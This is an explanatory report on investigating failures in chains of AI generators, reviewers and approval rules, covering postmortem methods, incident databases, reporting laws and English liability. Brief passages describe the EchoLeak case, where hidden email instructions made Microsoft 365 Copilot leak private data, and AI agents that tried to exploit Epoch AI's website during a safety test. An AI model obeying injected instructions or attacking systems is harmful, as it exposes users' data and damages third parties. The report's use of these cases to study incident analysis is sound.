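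Outsiders cannot fully explain EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that researchers discovered and Microsoft then fixed. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal private data. According to Ezell and colleagues, the public record does not establish whether the model mistook the instructions for a genuine request or recognized them as malicious and followed them anyway. Training the model to separate emails from requests would address only the first possibility.

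A promise to the shop's employees gives the vendor no reason to be candid, because the vendor worries about losing customers and paying damages. Ezell and colleagues think developers have little incentive to share some of their findings. They recommend that developers keep complete logs and lists of changes, and give investigators secure access in serious cases. A small customer is unlikely to get this after an incident, so it should try to negotiate it when buying the product. Anthropic had this access when it tested its reviewer on its own caching bug, but most deployers do not have it.

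### The double charges, controller by controller

A CAST analysis of the shop's incident starts by defining the loss and the rule that should have prevented it. Customers paid twice, so the rule is that the shop must never charge a card more than once for the same order. The investigator then lists the controllers and interviews the people among them.

Suppose the interviews add a few facts. The engineer who made the request had received a message that the change had passed all checks and needed no approval. Managers had adopted the release rule six months earlier to shorten a queue of waiting changes. Since then, they had looked at weekly figures for waiting times and rollbacks. In September, another small edit to the same shared file had made delivery prices disappear for an hour. Engineers fixed it but wrote no postmortem because no customer lost money.

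| Controller | Duty | Information available | Failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator: coding agent | Make the checkout tolerate slow replies without changing what customers pay | The request, the shared file and a simulated payment company that never took the first payment | It wrote a retry with no identifier | Use a simulator that sometimes takes the payment and replies late |
| Bug reviewer | Object to faulty behaviour | Twelve lines and a description that did not mention payments | It did not object | Supply a list of all code that uses the changed file |
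| Security reviewer | Object to security holes | The same lines and description | None within its duty | Leave it alone, unless the shop deliberately widens its duty |
| Approver: release rule | Send risky changes to a person | Line count, folder, test results and verdicts | It released a change that affected every payment | Judge a change by what depends on the file |
| Engineer who made the request | Describe the task and respond to problems | A message that no approval was needed, and no alarm | Nobody noticed the charges overnight | Add an alarm that compares charges with orders |
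| Management | Keep changes to payments in front of a qualified person | Figures for waiting times and rollbacks | It treated a folder name as a measure of risk | Test the rule on past incidents and give it an owner |

The release rule worked as its designers intended. Leveson argues that software usually contributes to accidents this way, by working as designed in a situation its designers did not foresee. The table also shows that both the bug reviewer and the release rule lacked information about which code depends on the shared file. A tool that lists those dependencies could correct both, so adding one is a better first step than adding another reviewer.

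Other faults lie in the connections between controllers. The reviewers relied on a description written by the agent whose work they were checking. Nobody was specifically responsible for asking what else used a shared file, so each stage could rely on another to do it. In the tank accident, company policy allowed any employee to order an evacuation, and *Engineering a Safer World* warns that everyone may then wait for someone else. The shop also missed a chance to learn from the September fault because its managers wanted a postmortem only when customers lost money.

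The shop should run the twelve lines through the revised chain before closing the postmortem. If the lines still pass, the recommendations have not fixed this failure. The September edit is a useful second test because it came through the same gap but did not involve payments.

### Two conclusions that stop too early

"The AI made a mistake" is true of the coding agent, but it gives the shop little to act on. The shop would probably respond by buying a different agent. Given the same request and simulator, the new agent may well write the same retry, just as models in the SPLASH experiments usually repeated a flaw whenever they attempted the same task. Google's chapter argues that an organisation can't "fix" people and should fix the systems around them. A company could easily forget this advice with an AI agent because it can replace the agent overnight, but doing so would leave the simulator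 and the release rule unchanged.

"The engineer should have checked" has the opposite weakness. It sounds like a remedy, but under the shop's own rule no check was necessary. Suppose the shop releases 200 small changes a week and a careful reading takes 15 minutes. Checking them all would take 50 hours, more than one person's full working week. Roda, in *When nobody checks the work* (2026), warns that AI tools may produce changes faster than people can check or fully understand them, and telling engineers to be more careful does not address that. The report on the tank similarly recommended that the company reinforce its operators' duty to respond to alarms, without addressing the misleading valve display or the false alarms.

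Both statements can still appear in a postmortem, as long as another question follows. The Friday Deploy's *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?* describes teams that write "human error" and promise to be more careful, and others that refuse to discuss a person's mistake because their culture is blameless. Both habits keep the investigator from learning why the mistake was easy to make.

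### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what often happens when an investigation stops at the nearest person. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took much of the blame although their instruments had misled them about the position of a valve.

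This pattern predates computers. Coupling trains by hand killed about 16,000 American railway workers and disabled 170,000 over seven years in the late 1800s, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Reasons for Accidents*. Railway managers blamed worker error. The death rate fell after the government banned coupling by hand, which suggests that the method was a larger problem than the workers' mistakes.

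A company can create a moral crumple zone while trying to become safer. Adding a human approver is a natural response to an AI failure, and Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* recommends senior review of AI-assisted changes that affect revenue or customers. But if the shop gives that reviewer 60 changes a day and a one-paragraph summary of each, the review will do little to prevent another double charge, and the reviewer can be blamed when one happens.

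In her account of management, Leveson assigns responsibility, authority and accountability to each controller. A moral crumple zone appears where a person has the accountability without the authority. To test for one, the shop can ask whether the approver has time to read the change, can see what it affects and can refuse it without trouble from a manager. The shop can also insert a few known defects and count how many the approver stops.

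Elish's idea does not excuse everyone involved with an AI system. An engineer who knowingly turns off an agent's confirmation requests and gives it access to live data has exercised real control. The postmortem should record that choice and what encouraged it, such as a deadline or too many pointless requests.

### Does blamelessness let companies off?

Some managers object that blameless postmortems remove accountability, and Stay SaaSy's blog post *Blameful Post-Mortems* argues that engineers should be willing to talk about fault. AI makes the objection stronger, because managers who bought an unsuitable product and the vendor that sold it may escape criticism if a postmortem concludes that the failure was "systemic".

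Allspaw replies that engineers are still accountable, because they have to explain their errors and help prevent others from repeating them. Code for America's *From Accident to Investment* calls this forward-looking accountability. The Friday Deploy adds that an engineer who ignores three warnings has probably shown poor judgement, unless every example in the documentation includes the option that skips them. Mistakes suggest a problem with the system when many people make the same one, and with the individual when one person makes them repeatedly.

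These are good answers for employees, who take part in the postmortem and can change how they work. CAST extends them to managers by treating managers as controllers. In Leveson's analysis of the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, operators increased the heat when it was already too high. They didn't know how fast the temperature was rising, and everyone believed a runaway reaction was impossible. Management had not trained them properly for the restart and had let them write their own instructions without having safety experts review them. An investigation that includes decisions like these doesn't excuse managers, and it can describe the decisions without recommending that anyone lose a job.

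Someone still has to decide which mistakes were honest. In a 2009 article, *Just Culture: Who Gets to Draw the Line?*, Dekker argued that whether an act is culpable always depends on context and interpretation, so it matters who makes the judgement. At the shop, the managers who adopted the release rule should not decide whether adopting it was reasonable. Someone from another part of the company, or outside it, would be more credible.

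These replies do little about vendors, but a blameless postmortem doesn't have to protect vendors. The promise not to blame exists so that people will speak freely, and that reason doesn't apply to a product. The shop can name the model and version, describe the failure, and list the evidence it requested from the vendor and what it received. If the vendor refuses to say whether it changed the model that week, the refusal belongs in the findings. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that insurers should encourage or provide thorough investigations of agent incidents, including the organisational decisions behind the technical failure. An insurer with many customers could demand records that a single shop could not.

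The people harmed are easy to overlook in a postmortem. DeVita (2023), in *Reckoning With the Harm We Do*, looks for a restorative just culture in software, an approach Dekker has also developed. In this approach, people ask who was hurt, what they need and who has to provide it. The shop could answer those questions on the first morning by refunding the duplicate charges and the overdraft fees, long before it agrees on why the reviewers missed the retry.

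### When an AI model writes the postmortem

AI models can speed up the tedious work of gathering messages, logs and times. Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer who writes about incidents, welcomes that help in Surfing Complexity's *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future* (2026), but objects to a model writing the report. He thinks this is more dangerous than using AI to write code, because code goes through tests even if nobody reads it closely, while a report has no comparable check (quoted in Elezea, 2026). He gives tests slightly too much credit, as the shop discovered, but a wrong explanation in a report can go uncorrected for longer than a wrong program.

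One industrial study supports this division of labour. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) tried AI agents on failures in the nightly software tests at Westermo, which makes networking equipment. Engineers valued the log evidence in the agents' reports, even when they rejected the proposed cause. They found the agents' confidence figures hard to interpret, and plausible but wrong conclusions could mislead an investigation. Using several agents instead of one made the reports no better, took about three times as long and cost twice as much.

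Writing a postmortem also teaches the person who writes it. In *From Junior to Senior* (2026), a study of how engineers work with AI, the first participant had the coding tool Cursor draft a postmortem and then edited it. The researchers asked later participants to write without AI so that they would reflect on their answers and understand them. This was a precaution, and the researchers did not compare the two kinds of postmortem. Datadog, which sells monitoring software and has built a tool that drafts postmortems, similarly warns in *How We Optimized LLM Use for Cost, Quality, and Safety* that people would learn less if they mistook the AI draft for the final version.

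A sensible arrangement is for the model to build the timeline, linking each entry to the original record, and for the people involved to write the explanation. The shop's engineer should write down what they expected the change to do before reading any AI draft, because a fluent explanation that begins with the double charges could easily replace their memory of what they were thinking that evening.

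## What can incident databases and mandatory reports show about failures with several stages?

Companies usually keep their postmortems private, so outsiders comparing failures across companies have to rely on public incident databases, built mostly from press reports, or on the few reports that new laws require AI developers to send to governments. A database entry can show that a failure happened and often who was involved, but it rarely shows which stage let the error through. The mandatory reports could contain more, but the laws cover only severe harms and mainly require developers to report.

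### How the two main databases collect cases

Anyone can submit a news story or other report to the AI Incident Database, and human editors group reports of the same event under one numbered incident. An incident is any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) put the total at more than 750 incidents. By mid-November 2026, the numbering on the database's home page had reached 1828.

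The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a largely automatic alternative, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps. A news service scans over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these events a day concern AI. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents (actual harm), hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the monitor keeps the most common label. Another model writes a title, a summary and other details from three of the articles, and checks whether a similar entry already exists.

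The resulting totals are large but unstable. Two copies of the OECD's list from the same week in mid-September 2026 show about 17,629 and about 17,048 incidents and hazards. The OECD's methodology page gives the daily intake as around 10 in one place and around 30 in another. The AI Incident Database grows much more slowly. It added 148 incidents from May to July, fewer than two a day (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*).

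### What an entry can record about a chain

Neither database was designed for failures that pass through several AI systems, and it shows in the fields:

| Question about the chain | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Were several companies or systems involved? | An entry can list several alleged developers and deployers | Only the summary can show this |
| In what order did the stages act? | Only the title, description or linked reports can show this | Only the summary or linked articles can show this |
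| Did a reviewer miss the error? | No standard field | No standard field |
| Is the cause uncertain or disputed? | Titles use words such as "reportedly", and one taxonomy separates known causes from likely ones | A model writes one explanation of why the event counts as an incident or hazard |

Some titles in Atherton's list describe a sequence. In Incident 1587, a security company's AI-assisted threat report allegedly led to the blocking of another company's web domains. In Incident 1573, an Indian tribunal reportedly relied on legal precedents that an AI system had invented. It is unclear from the title whether a lawyer submitted the precedents and the tribunal, as reviewer, failed to check them, or the tribunal's own staff produced them, which would make the tribunal the generator's user as well. To find every case in which a human reviewer missed an AI error, a researcher would have to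 read the linked reports one by one.

The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy comes closest to recording causes. For each incident, an analyst notes what the system was for, which techniques it used and which technical fault probably explains the failure, and marks each answer as known or only likely. In 2024, the taxonomy covered 188 incidents, about a quarter of the database. Its labels are broad; Ezell and colleagues mention a chatbot whose offensive remarks about minorities were classified as "distributional bias". With internal records, an investigator might have learned whether the instructions to the people rating the chatbot's answers had introduced the bias.

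Repeated failures are also hard to classify. The database's editors can record a case as a "variant" of an earlier incident if it involves the same system, similar harm and the same cause, but press reports often lack the detail to establish that the cause was the same. Paeth and colleagues compare two accidents involving the same type of self-driving vehicle, one caused by unexpected braking on a highway and the other by a misidentified stop sign. If the reports described only the collisions, editors could not tell that the causes differed.

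Language models can apply labels faster, but they work from the same reports. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses them to classify the AI Incident Database's reports under five taxonomies, with a pilot that compared eight models with expert reviewers. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites work by Mylius, who used language models to infer candidate causes from incident reports and arrange them in fault trees. Such methods can suggest what to investigate, but they can't show whether a reviewer saw the checkout code if no reporter asked.

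### One entry, traced

The OECD monitor contains a case from February 2026 that looks like a typical chain failure. *AI-Generated Code Causes Production Failure and Employee Firing at Indian Startup* describes how a developer at an Indian AI company deployed AI-generated code that caused a major failure in the live system. The company dismissed the developer.

The entry describes the circumstances in some detail. According to its summary, the company had strongly encouraged its staff to use AI coding tools, the developer was working to tight deadlines, the code was hard to debug, and oversight was insufficient. The remaining fields classify the industry as IT infrastructure, the affected groups as workers and business, the harm as economic, and the AI system's task as content generation.

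The entry omits almost everything an investigator would need: the company, the coding tool, the bug, how long the failure lasted, which tests ran, and whether any person or AI model reviewed the code. "Insufficient oversight" could therefore mean that the company had no reviewer, that a reviewer approved the code without understanding it, or that the developer bypassed a required check. The company would need to add a check in the first case and improve the existing one in the second. In the third, the dismissal might be easier to defend. The dismissal shows whom the employer held responsible, but it is poor evidence of what caused the failure.

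The AI-written explanation adds the doubtful claim that the event is an incident because a production system is "critical infrastructure". That term normally refers to services such as electricity, water and hospitals, and nothing in the entry suggests that the startup ran one. Harm to property would be a better reason, and it would match the entry's harm field. A researcher who used these explanations to count incidents involving critical infrastructure would get an inflated number.

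Entries based on a first-hand account can be better. Incident 1828 in the AI Incident Database links to a report by Epoch AI, a research organisation whose website AI agents tried to exploit during a safety test. The report names Trajectory Labs, the testing company that operated the agents, which identified them as publicly available frontier models. It does not name the models or their developers because Epoch AI had not independently verified which ones were involved. Explaining this omission is more useful for attribution than naming developers on the basis of a confident guess.

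### Why the counts are not rates

Both databases depend heavily on what journalists choose to report, so their totals are likely too low, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* warns. The shortfall is also uneven, because a deepfake of a politician is more newsworthy than 340 duplicate card payments, and a failure inside a company may reach the press only if an employee talks.

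Editors' choices also affect which incidents are recorded. Of the 148 incidents added from May to July, at least 15 concern Kosovo, more than the 11 in the category for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Atherton explains that reports about the country's election prompted a search for earlier local cases, and warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The AI Incident Database publishes views of its reporting lag and of the outlets behind its reports, so users can examine some of these effects.

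Automatic collection introduces different errors. The OECD's software adds articles to an event for four days, and later articles are likely to become separate entries, according to its methodology page. This especially affects chain failures, because the cause often emerges late. Anthropic published its explanation of the Claude Code problems weeks after users began complaining, so a story about the cause could easily have become a second incident. Definitions of an AI incident also differ, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on one.

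For anyone studying reviewers, the most serious gap is the missing record of errors that reviewers caught. Both databases accept some cases without harm, which the AI Incident Database calls near harms and the OECD calls hazards, but these still have to become public. A defect that a second reviewer stops after the first one missed it does not normally make the news. Suppose the agents at each of two companies write a total of 50 defective changes, and reviewers let 2 through at one company and 7 at the other. If the press reports one escaped defect from each, the two companies look the same in a database.

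Even a complete list of escapes would not give a rate, which requires the number of uses:

incident rate = incidents ÷ uses

Measured by incidents per change, a coding tool with 12 incidents in a million changes is safer than one with 3 in 100,000, which is 30 per million. A database reader sees only the 12 and the 3, not the number of changes. The OECD divides its incidents by the number of AI news events and reports that the share has fallen. This share describes news coverage, and it could fall because journalists wrote more about AI companies' stock prices.

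### What a better record would contain

Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to supply what the press cannot. They separate the material that belongs in every incident report from more sensitive records that companies should keep for investigators:

- **In the report:** the exact version of the model and system, settings such as the random seed, the tools the agent could use and what access they gave, and logs with private details removed.
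- **Kept for investigators:** besides the complete logs and lists of changes mentioned earlier, any errors the tools returned, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it.

Their most important recommendation for chains is to log every component separately. They note that one model may write a response while another judges whether it is acceptable, and both models' logs can help explain a failure. Such logs from the startup in India could at least have shown readers whether a reviewer existed.

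The framework still centres on a single agent and what went wrong in or around it. A report on a chain would also need fields for the order of the stages, what each reviewer received and decided, and the rule that the gate applied. It should also allow competing explanations and name who holds each. A record of the December failure at Amazon could then include both the company's explanation and the one from the Financial Times' sources, without an editor having to choose between them.

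Companies have a strong reason not to publish any of this. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, argues that a frank written account of harm may become evidence against the company that wrote it. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) recommends that companies collect incidents internally and have their lawyers help turn them into engineering requirements. That should improve each company's products, but other companies would learn little from it. McGregor also suggests that governments begin with security incidents, because working systems for sharing software vulnerabilities already exist and the politics are easier. A system that began there would probably have covered the attempted exploits of Epoch AI's website but not the shop's double charges.

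Standards may eventually make records more consistent. According to McGregor, the OECD's common reporting framework prompted work at the standards bodies ETSI and ISO, and H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define the main terms and create a path to federal reporting.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Governments can compel companies to report what they would otherwise keep private. The main duties are narrow, however:

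| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk AI system | A serious incident | 15 days in most cases, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | Applicable since 2 August 2026, with the complications below |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | A serious incident | Without undue delay | Applicable since 2 August 2025 |
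| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

"Provider" is the AI Act's term for roughly what this account calls a developer. High-risk systems include some that screen job applicants or assess credit, and safety components of certain regulated products. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* requires the provider to report to national market surveillance authorities once it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than the deadlines in the table. The provider must also investigate, and before informing the authorities it may not alter the system in a way that could affect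 a later evaluation of the causes.

The Act's logging duties would help such an investigation. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months would have been long enough to cover a latent fault like the one behind Microsoft's November outage. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by product legislation.

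The Omnibus did not postpone the reporting duty in Article 73. Digital Policy Alert's tracking page, *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, lists that duty as applicable to product-related systems since 2 August 2026. However, the Omnibus did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, as well as the deployer's duty to tell the provider about a serious incident. A provider might therefore have to report a failure that nobody was required to tell it about. The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems placed on the market before the new dates, unless their design later changes significantly. On a literal reading, Article 73 may have little practical effect before December 2027.

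Guidance has not settled these questions. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025 and took comments until 7 November, but it does not appear to have published a final version. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) lists early warning for authorities and accountability for providers among the draft's aims. The separate duty for general-purpose models is clearer. Under *Article 113*, which sets the Act's dates, the chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has published a template for this duty. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, according to the Commission, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

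### Several companies, and failures below the threshold

Suppose a bank uses one company's model to score loan applicants and another company's model to review the scores, and an employee approves the decisions. The scores discriminate unlawfully, and the reviewing model misses it. Once the rules fully apply, the first company must report as the provider of a high-risk system. The bank must inform that company and the authorities, and keep its logs. The second company must report only if its model also counts as high-risk, which depends on the model's intended purpose. The bank could itself become the provider if it had put its name on the scoring model or substantially modified it.

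The definition of a serious incident covers harm to which a system leads "directly or indirectly", so an employee's approval doesn't remove the provider's duty to report. But no company has to produce a single account of the whole chain, and the one that must report may know little about the bank's gate. The two American laws place the duty on the developers of the most advanced models, who may know even less about how a customer arranged its reviewers.

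Most of the failures described so far would not be reportable under the AI Act. Its definition of a serious incident requires a death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). DLA Piper notes that many of these terms are vague or undefined. Neither the shop's coding agent nor Claude Code is a high-risk system under the Act. Even a bank outage that began with a high-risk system might not qualify if service returned the same day, because the disruption would not be irreversible.

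California's threshold is higher still. A critical safety incident there means, roughly, death or injury resulting from stolen model weights or loss of control over a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The deletion at Amazon, the outdated wiki advice and the double charges would all fall far below this threshold, as would many errors that the last reviewer in a chain caught just in time. "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that New York's law will apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

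### What aviation does differently

In aviation, separate independent bodies investigate accidents and collect reports of near misses. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes. It doesn't regulate airlines or build aircraft. It can compel companies to produce evidence, and airliners carry recorders designed to survive a crash. The law also keeps the Board's own reports out of lawsuits for damages, which eases the problem McGregor describes. No comparable body investigates AI failures, so the public often depends on the company involved for information, as it did with Claude Code and Kiro.

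Independent investigation would improve access to evidence, but it would not settle what counts as the cause. For the Comair crash, the Board named the pilots' failure to check their position as the probable cause, while the later CAST analysis gave much more weight to the conditions around the pilots. An AI investigation board that had to name one probable cause would face the same difficulty if three reviewers had all approved a defect.

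Scale is another obstacle. Airline crashes are rare and obvious, while a single company's chain can process thousands of code changes a day. A national board could examine a few severe AI failures a year. For the rest, NASA's confidential reporting system is a closer model, because it collects small errors too. But NASA warns that because the reports are voluntary, they can't show how often a hazard occurs, a weakness the AI databases share. Aviation accident rates rely on separate records of flights and hours flown, and AI has no public equivalent.

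*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) draws on other sectors' systems to recommend combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones and reports from the public. Voluntary reporting would need a different incentive from the one used in aviation. Reporting can spare a pilot a penalty from the regulator, but an engineer at the shop has more to fear from an employer or a lawsuit, so confidentiality would matter more than immunity. A confidential scheme could have collected a report of the September fault that hid the shop's delivery prices. No law required such a report, and newspapers would not have covered the fault, but another shop with a gate based on folder names could have learned from it.

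## Whom can an injured party sue, and how can causation be proved?

An injured party can sue the companies and people behind an AI system, but not the system itself. It isn't a legal person, so it owes no duties and has no money to pay damages. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) notes that American law treats AI as property, and that Idaho and Utah have passed statutes denying it personhood. The claimant must therefore show that a company or person broke a promise, acted carelessly or supplied a defective product, and that this conduct caused the harm.

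The double charges at the shop cost customers money but injured nobody, which rules out several kinds of claim. A second invented example, in which a patient is injured, lets us compare those too. A woman moves from Boston to Leeds and goes into an NHS hospital with a blood clot. One company's AI generator calculates her dose of a blood-thinning drug. Two AI reviewers, each from a different company, check the dose, and a rule sends it to the ward unless one of them objects. Her American records give her weight as 132 pounds, but the generator treats this as 132 kilograms and more than doubles the dose. The hospital's software sends the reviewers the number without the unit. Neither objects, and the patient has a serious bleed.

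### The routes to a defendant

| Route | What the claimant has to prove | The shop's customer | The patient in Leeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | A broken promise and a resulting loss | The shop | Usually nobody, because NHS patients have no contract with the hospital |
| Negligence | A duty of care, a careless breach of it, and foreseeable harm that the breach caused | Difficult, because the loss is only money | The hospital and possibly the three developers |
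| Product liability | A defect that caused the harm, without any need to prove carelessness | Nobody | In England, only the maker of a physical product that contains the AI |
| Employer's liability | A wrong that an employee committed at work | The shop, if the customer could have sued the employee | The hospital, if a member of staff was careless |

The customer's claim against the shop is simple because the shop agreed on a price and charged it twice. A negligence claim would be harder because English courts seldom award damages for purely financial loss unless the defendant took on responsibility for preventing it.

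An employer's liability for its staff, which lawyers call vicarious liability, does not extend to its software. It covers only wrongs committed by another person, and an AI system cannot commit a legal wrong. But if a hospital engineer carelessly removed the units from the records, the hospital would be vicariously liable.

### The English view of the overdose

English courts have heard few cases about AI. To reduce the uncertainty, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and academics chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement in July 2026 on unintended harm from AI. It is not binding, but lawyers expect judges to take it seriously. The Taskforce concludes that existing law can handle most of these claims. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce expects that companies in an AI supply chain will allocate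 liability mainly through contracts, and that negligence law will often decide claims where no contract applies.

The hospital owes its patient a duty of care whether or not it uses AI. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports the Taskforce's view that professionals who fail to oversee an AI system's outputs are likely to be negligent. The hospital could reply that it installed two reviewers to provide that oversight, which is some evidence of care. But it also withheld the unit that both reviewers needed, and its rule allowed the dose without a pharmacist's review.

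The developers' duties are less certain. In the Taskforce's example of a tool that interprets medical scans, the developer may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool's errors were likely, hard for radiologists to detect and harmful. A dosing system that doesn't check units could meet the same conditions. The Taskforce thinks the company that built the underlying general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. A&O Shearman warns that application developers are in a "squeezed middle", because their customers can make claims against them while the model's developer may accept little liability in its own contract.

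The patient can also avoid much of this difficulty by suing an organisation that owes a non-delegable duty, which means it remains liable even when it hands the work to someone else. The Taskforce gives nearly the same example, in which an NHS trust uses an outside company's diagnostic tool and cannot escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect. The trust could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable steps itself.

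These duties are rare. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) explains that the duty in *Woodland v Essex County Council*, the 2013 case that set out the main features of such duties, covered negligence by the outside contractor. It is therefore unclear whether the patient would succeed if the hospital and all three developers had been careful. She would also have no easy claim under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which imposes liability without fault but generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product. A dosing system built into an infusion pump would probably qualify, while the same system supplied as an online service would not. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing that limit.

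### Applying the but-for test to a company's conduct

In a negligence claim, courts apply the but-for test by considering what would have happened if the defendant had taken reasonable care. An engineer could call both reviewers' misses but-for causes, because an objection from either would have blocked the overdose. But that alone is not enough for the patient to win against a reviewer's developer. She has to show that the developer should have done something differently, such as making its reviewer reject any weight without a unit, and that this would probably have stopped the dose.

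Replaying the chain could provide evidence of causation. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) reports that the Taskforce thinks experts can sometimes fill gaps in the facts through experiments, including simulations that compare different inputs or guardrails. In a civil case, the claimant has to prove causation is more likely than not, so a result above 50% matters more than a large improvement. Suppose a reviewer objects to the overdose in 2% of runs without the unit and 40% of runs with it. The reviewer objects 20 times as often when the unit is included, but would probably still have missed the error.

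The hospital's position is different because its omission affected both reviewers. If each reviewer objects in 40% of runs when it sees the unit, and neither sees the other's verdict, both would miss the error in 36% of runs (0.6 × 0.6) and at least one would object in the other 64%. On these figures the omission was probably a but-for cause, even though supplying the unit to either reviewer alone would probably not have prevented the overdose. An expert who tested only one reviewer would therefore wrongly conclude that the omission probably made no difference. A judge need not treat 64% as the probability for this patient, especially if the hospital cannot show that the replay used the original models and settings.

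The generator's developer might argue that a warning about units would have made no difference because the hospital would have ignored it. Canada's Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995), which the Taskforce cites on how responsibility can fall on both a doctor and a supplier. An implant manufacturer had failed to warn surgeons, and the court did not let it escape liability by arguing that the surgeon would not have passed the warning on. English courts do not have to follow the decision, but it gives claimants a good answer to a company that argues the next stage would probably have failed anyway.

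A defendant can also argue that a later event broke the chain of causation. A criminal's independent decision to misuse a knife usually breaks the chain, so the knife's manufacturer is not liable for the injury. The Taskforce treats an AI system's autonomous acts more like those of a child, whose limited autonomy usually does not break the chain. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the Taskforce's conclusion that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for such acts unless they were unforeseeable. The generator's developer would therefore struggle to argue that the reviewers' approvals broke the chain, especially if it sold its system for use with reviewers.

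### When the but-for test gives no answer

Suppose the hospital buys a third reviewer from another company and lets any two approvals be enough. All three reviewers then approve the overdose because their developers carelessly ignored units. Under the but-for test, no single reviewer caused the overdose, since the other two approvals would have been enough without it. Each developer could make the same argument in court.

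Under the English law principle of material contribution to damage, a defendant who contributed to a harm can be liable even if it would have happened without their contribution. Courts have mainly used the principle in industrial disease and clinical negligence cases. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court recently endorsed it more generally, and that the Taskforce sees no reason in principle why it could not apply to AI.

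The Taskforce illustrates the principle with two waste plants, one run by people and the other by an AI system. Each negligently releases the same amount of waste into a river, and together they raise pollution above a threshold. But if neither plant's waste would have been enough alone, each release passes the ordinary but-for test. The principle makes a difference if a third plant does the same and any two would have been enough, as with the three reviewers.

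Lawyers describe its limits differently. Mishcon de Reya applies it where no single contribution was necessary or sufficient, which fits the three approvals. It would not fit a hospital that released a dose on any one approval, because each approval would then be sufficient. Mandagere instead requires several wrongdoers whose collective action was necessary for the damage, which fits both arrangements. A reviewer's developer may also argue that it merely failed to prevent harm that another company's generator caused, and courts have been less willing to impose liability for overlapping omissions of this kind.

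None of this matters if one company is responsible for all three reviewers. The hospital could not defend one careless choice by saying that its other two would have caused the same harm. The number of companies that breached a duty therefore matters more to a court than the number of stages.

Material increase in risk is a separate and narrower exception. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services*, several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and scientists could not show which employer's asbestos had caused their cancer. The House of Lords held each employer liable because each had materially increased the risk. The Taskforce suggests that courts might take a similar approach to AI because it is opaque.

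Extending the *Fairchild* exception to most chains seems hard to justify. In *Fairchild* no experiment could identify the source of the disease, but an expert can often rerun a reviewer and measure how an instruction or a missing file affects its decision. The extension would be more plausible if nobody could replay the decision. Even then, courts have so far confined the exception to personal injury, so it might help the patient in Leeds but probably not the shop's customers.

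If a defendant's breach of duty made the facts hard to prove, a court can view the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically, under a principle from *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company*. Mandagere reports that this might help where a developer should have recorded certain inputs, or a professional should have recorded why they trusted an output. If the hospital should have kept the messages it sent to the reviewers but deleted them, a judge could more readily accept that the unit was missing. The principle helps less if the defendant had no duty to keep the record.

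### The new European rules on defective products

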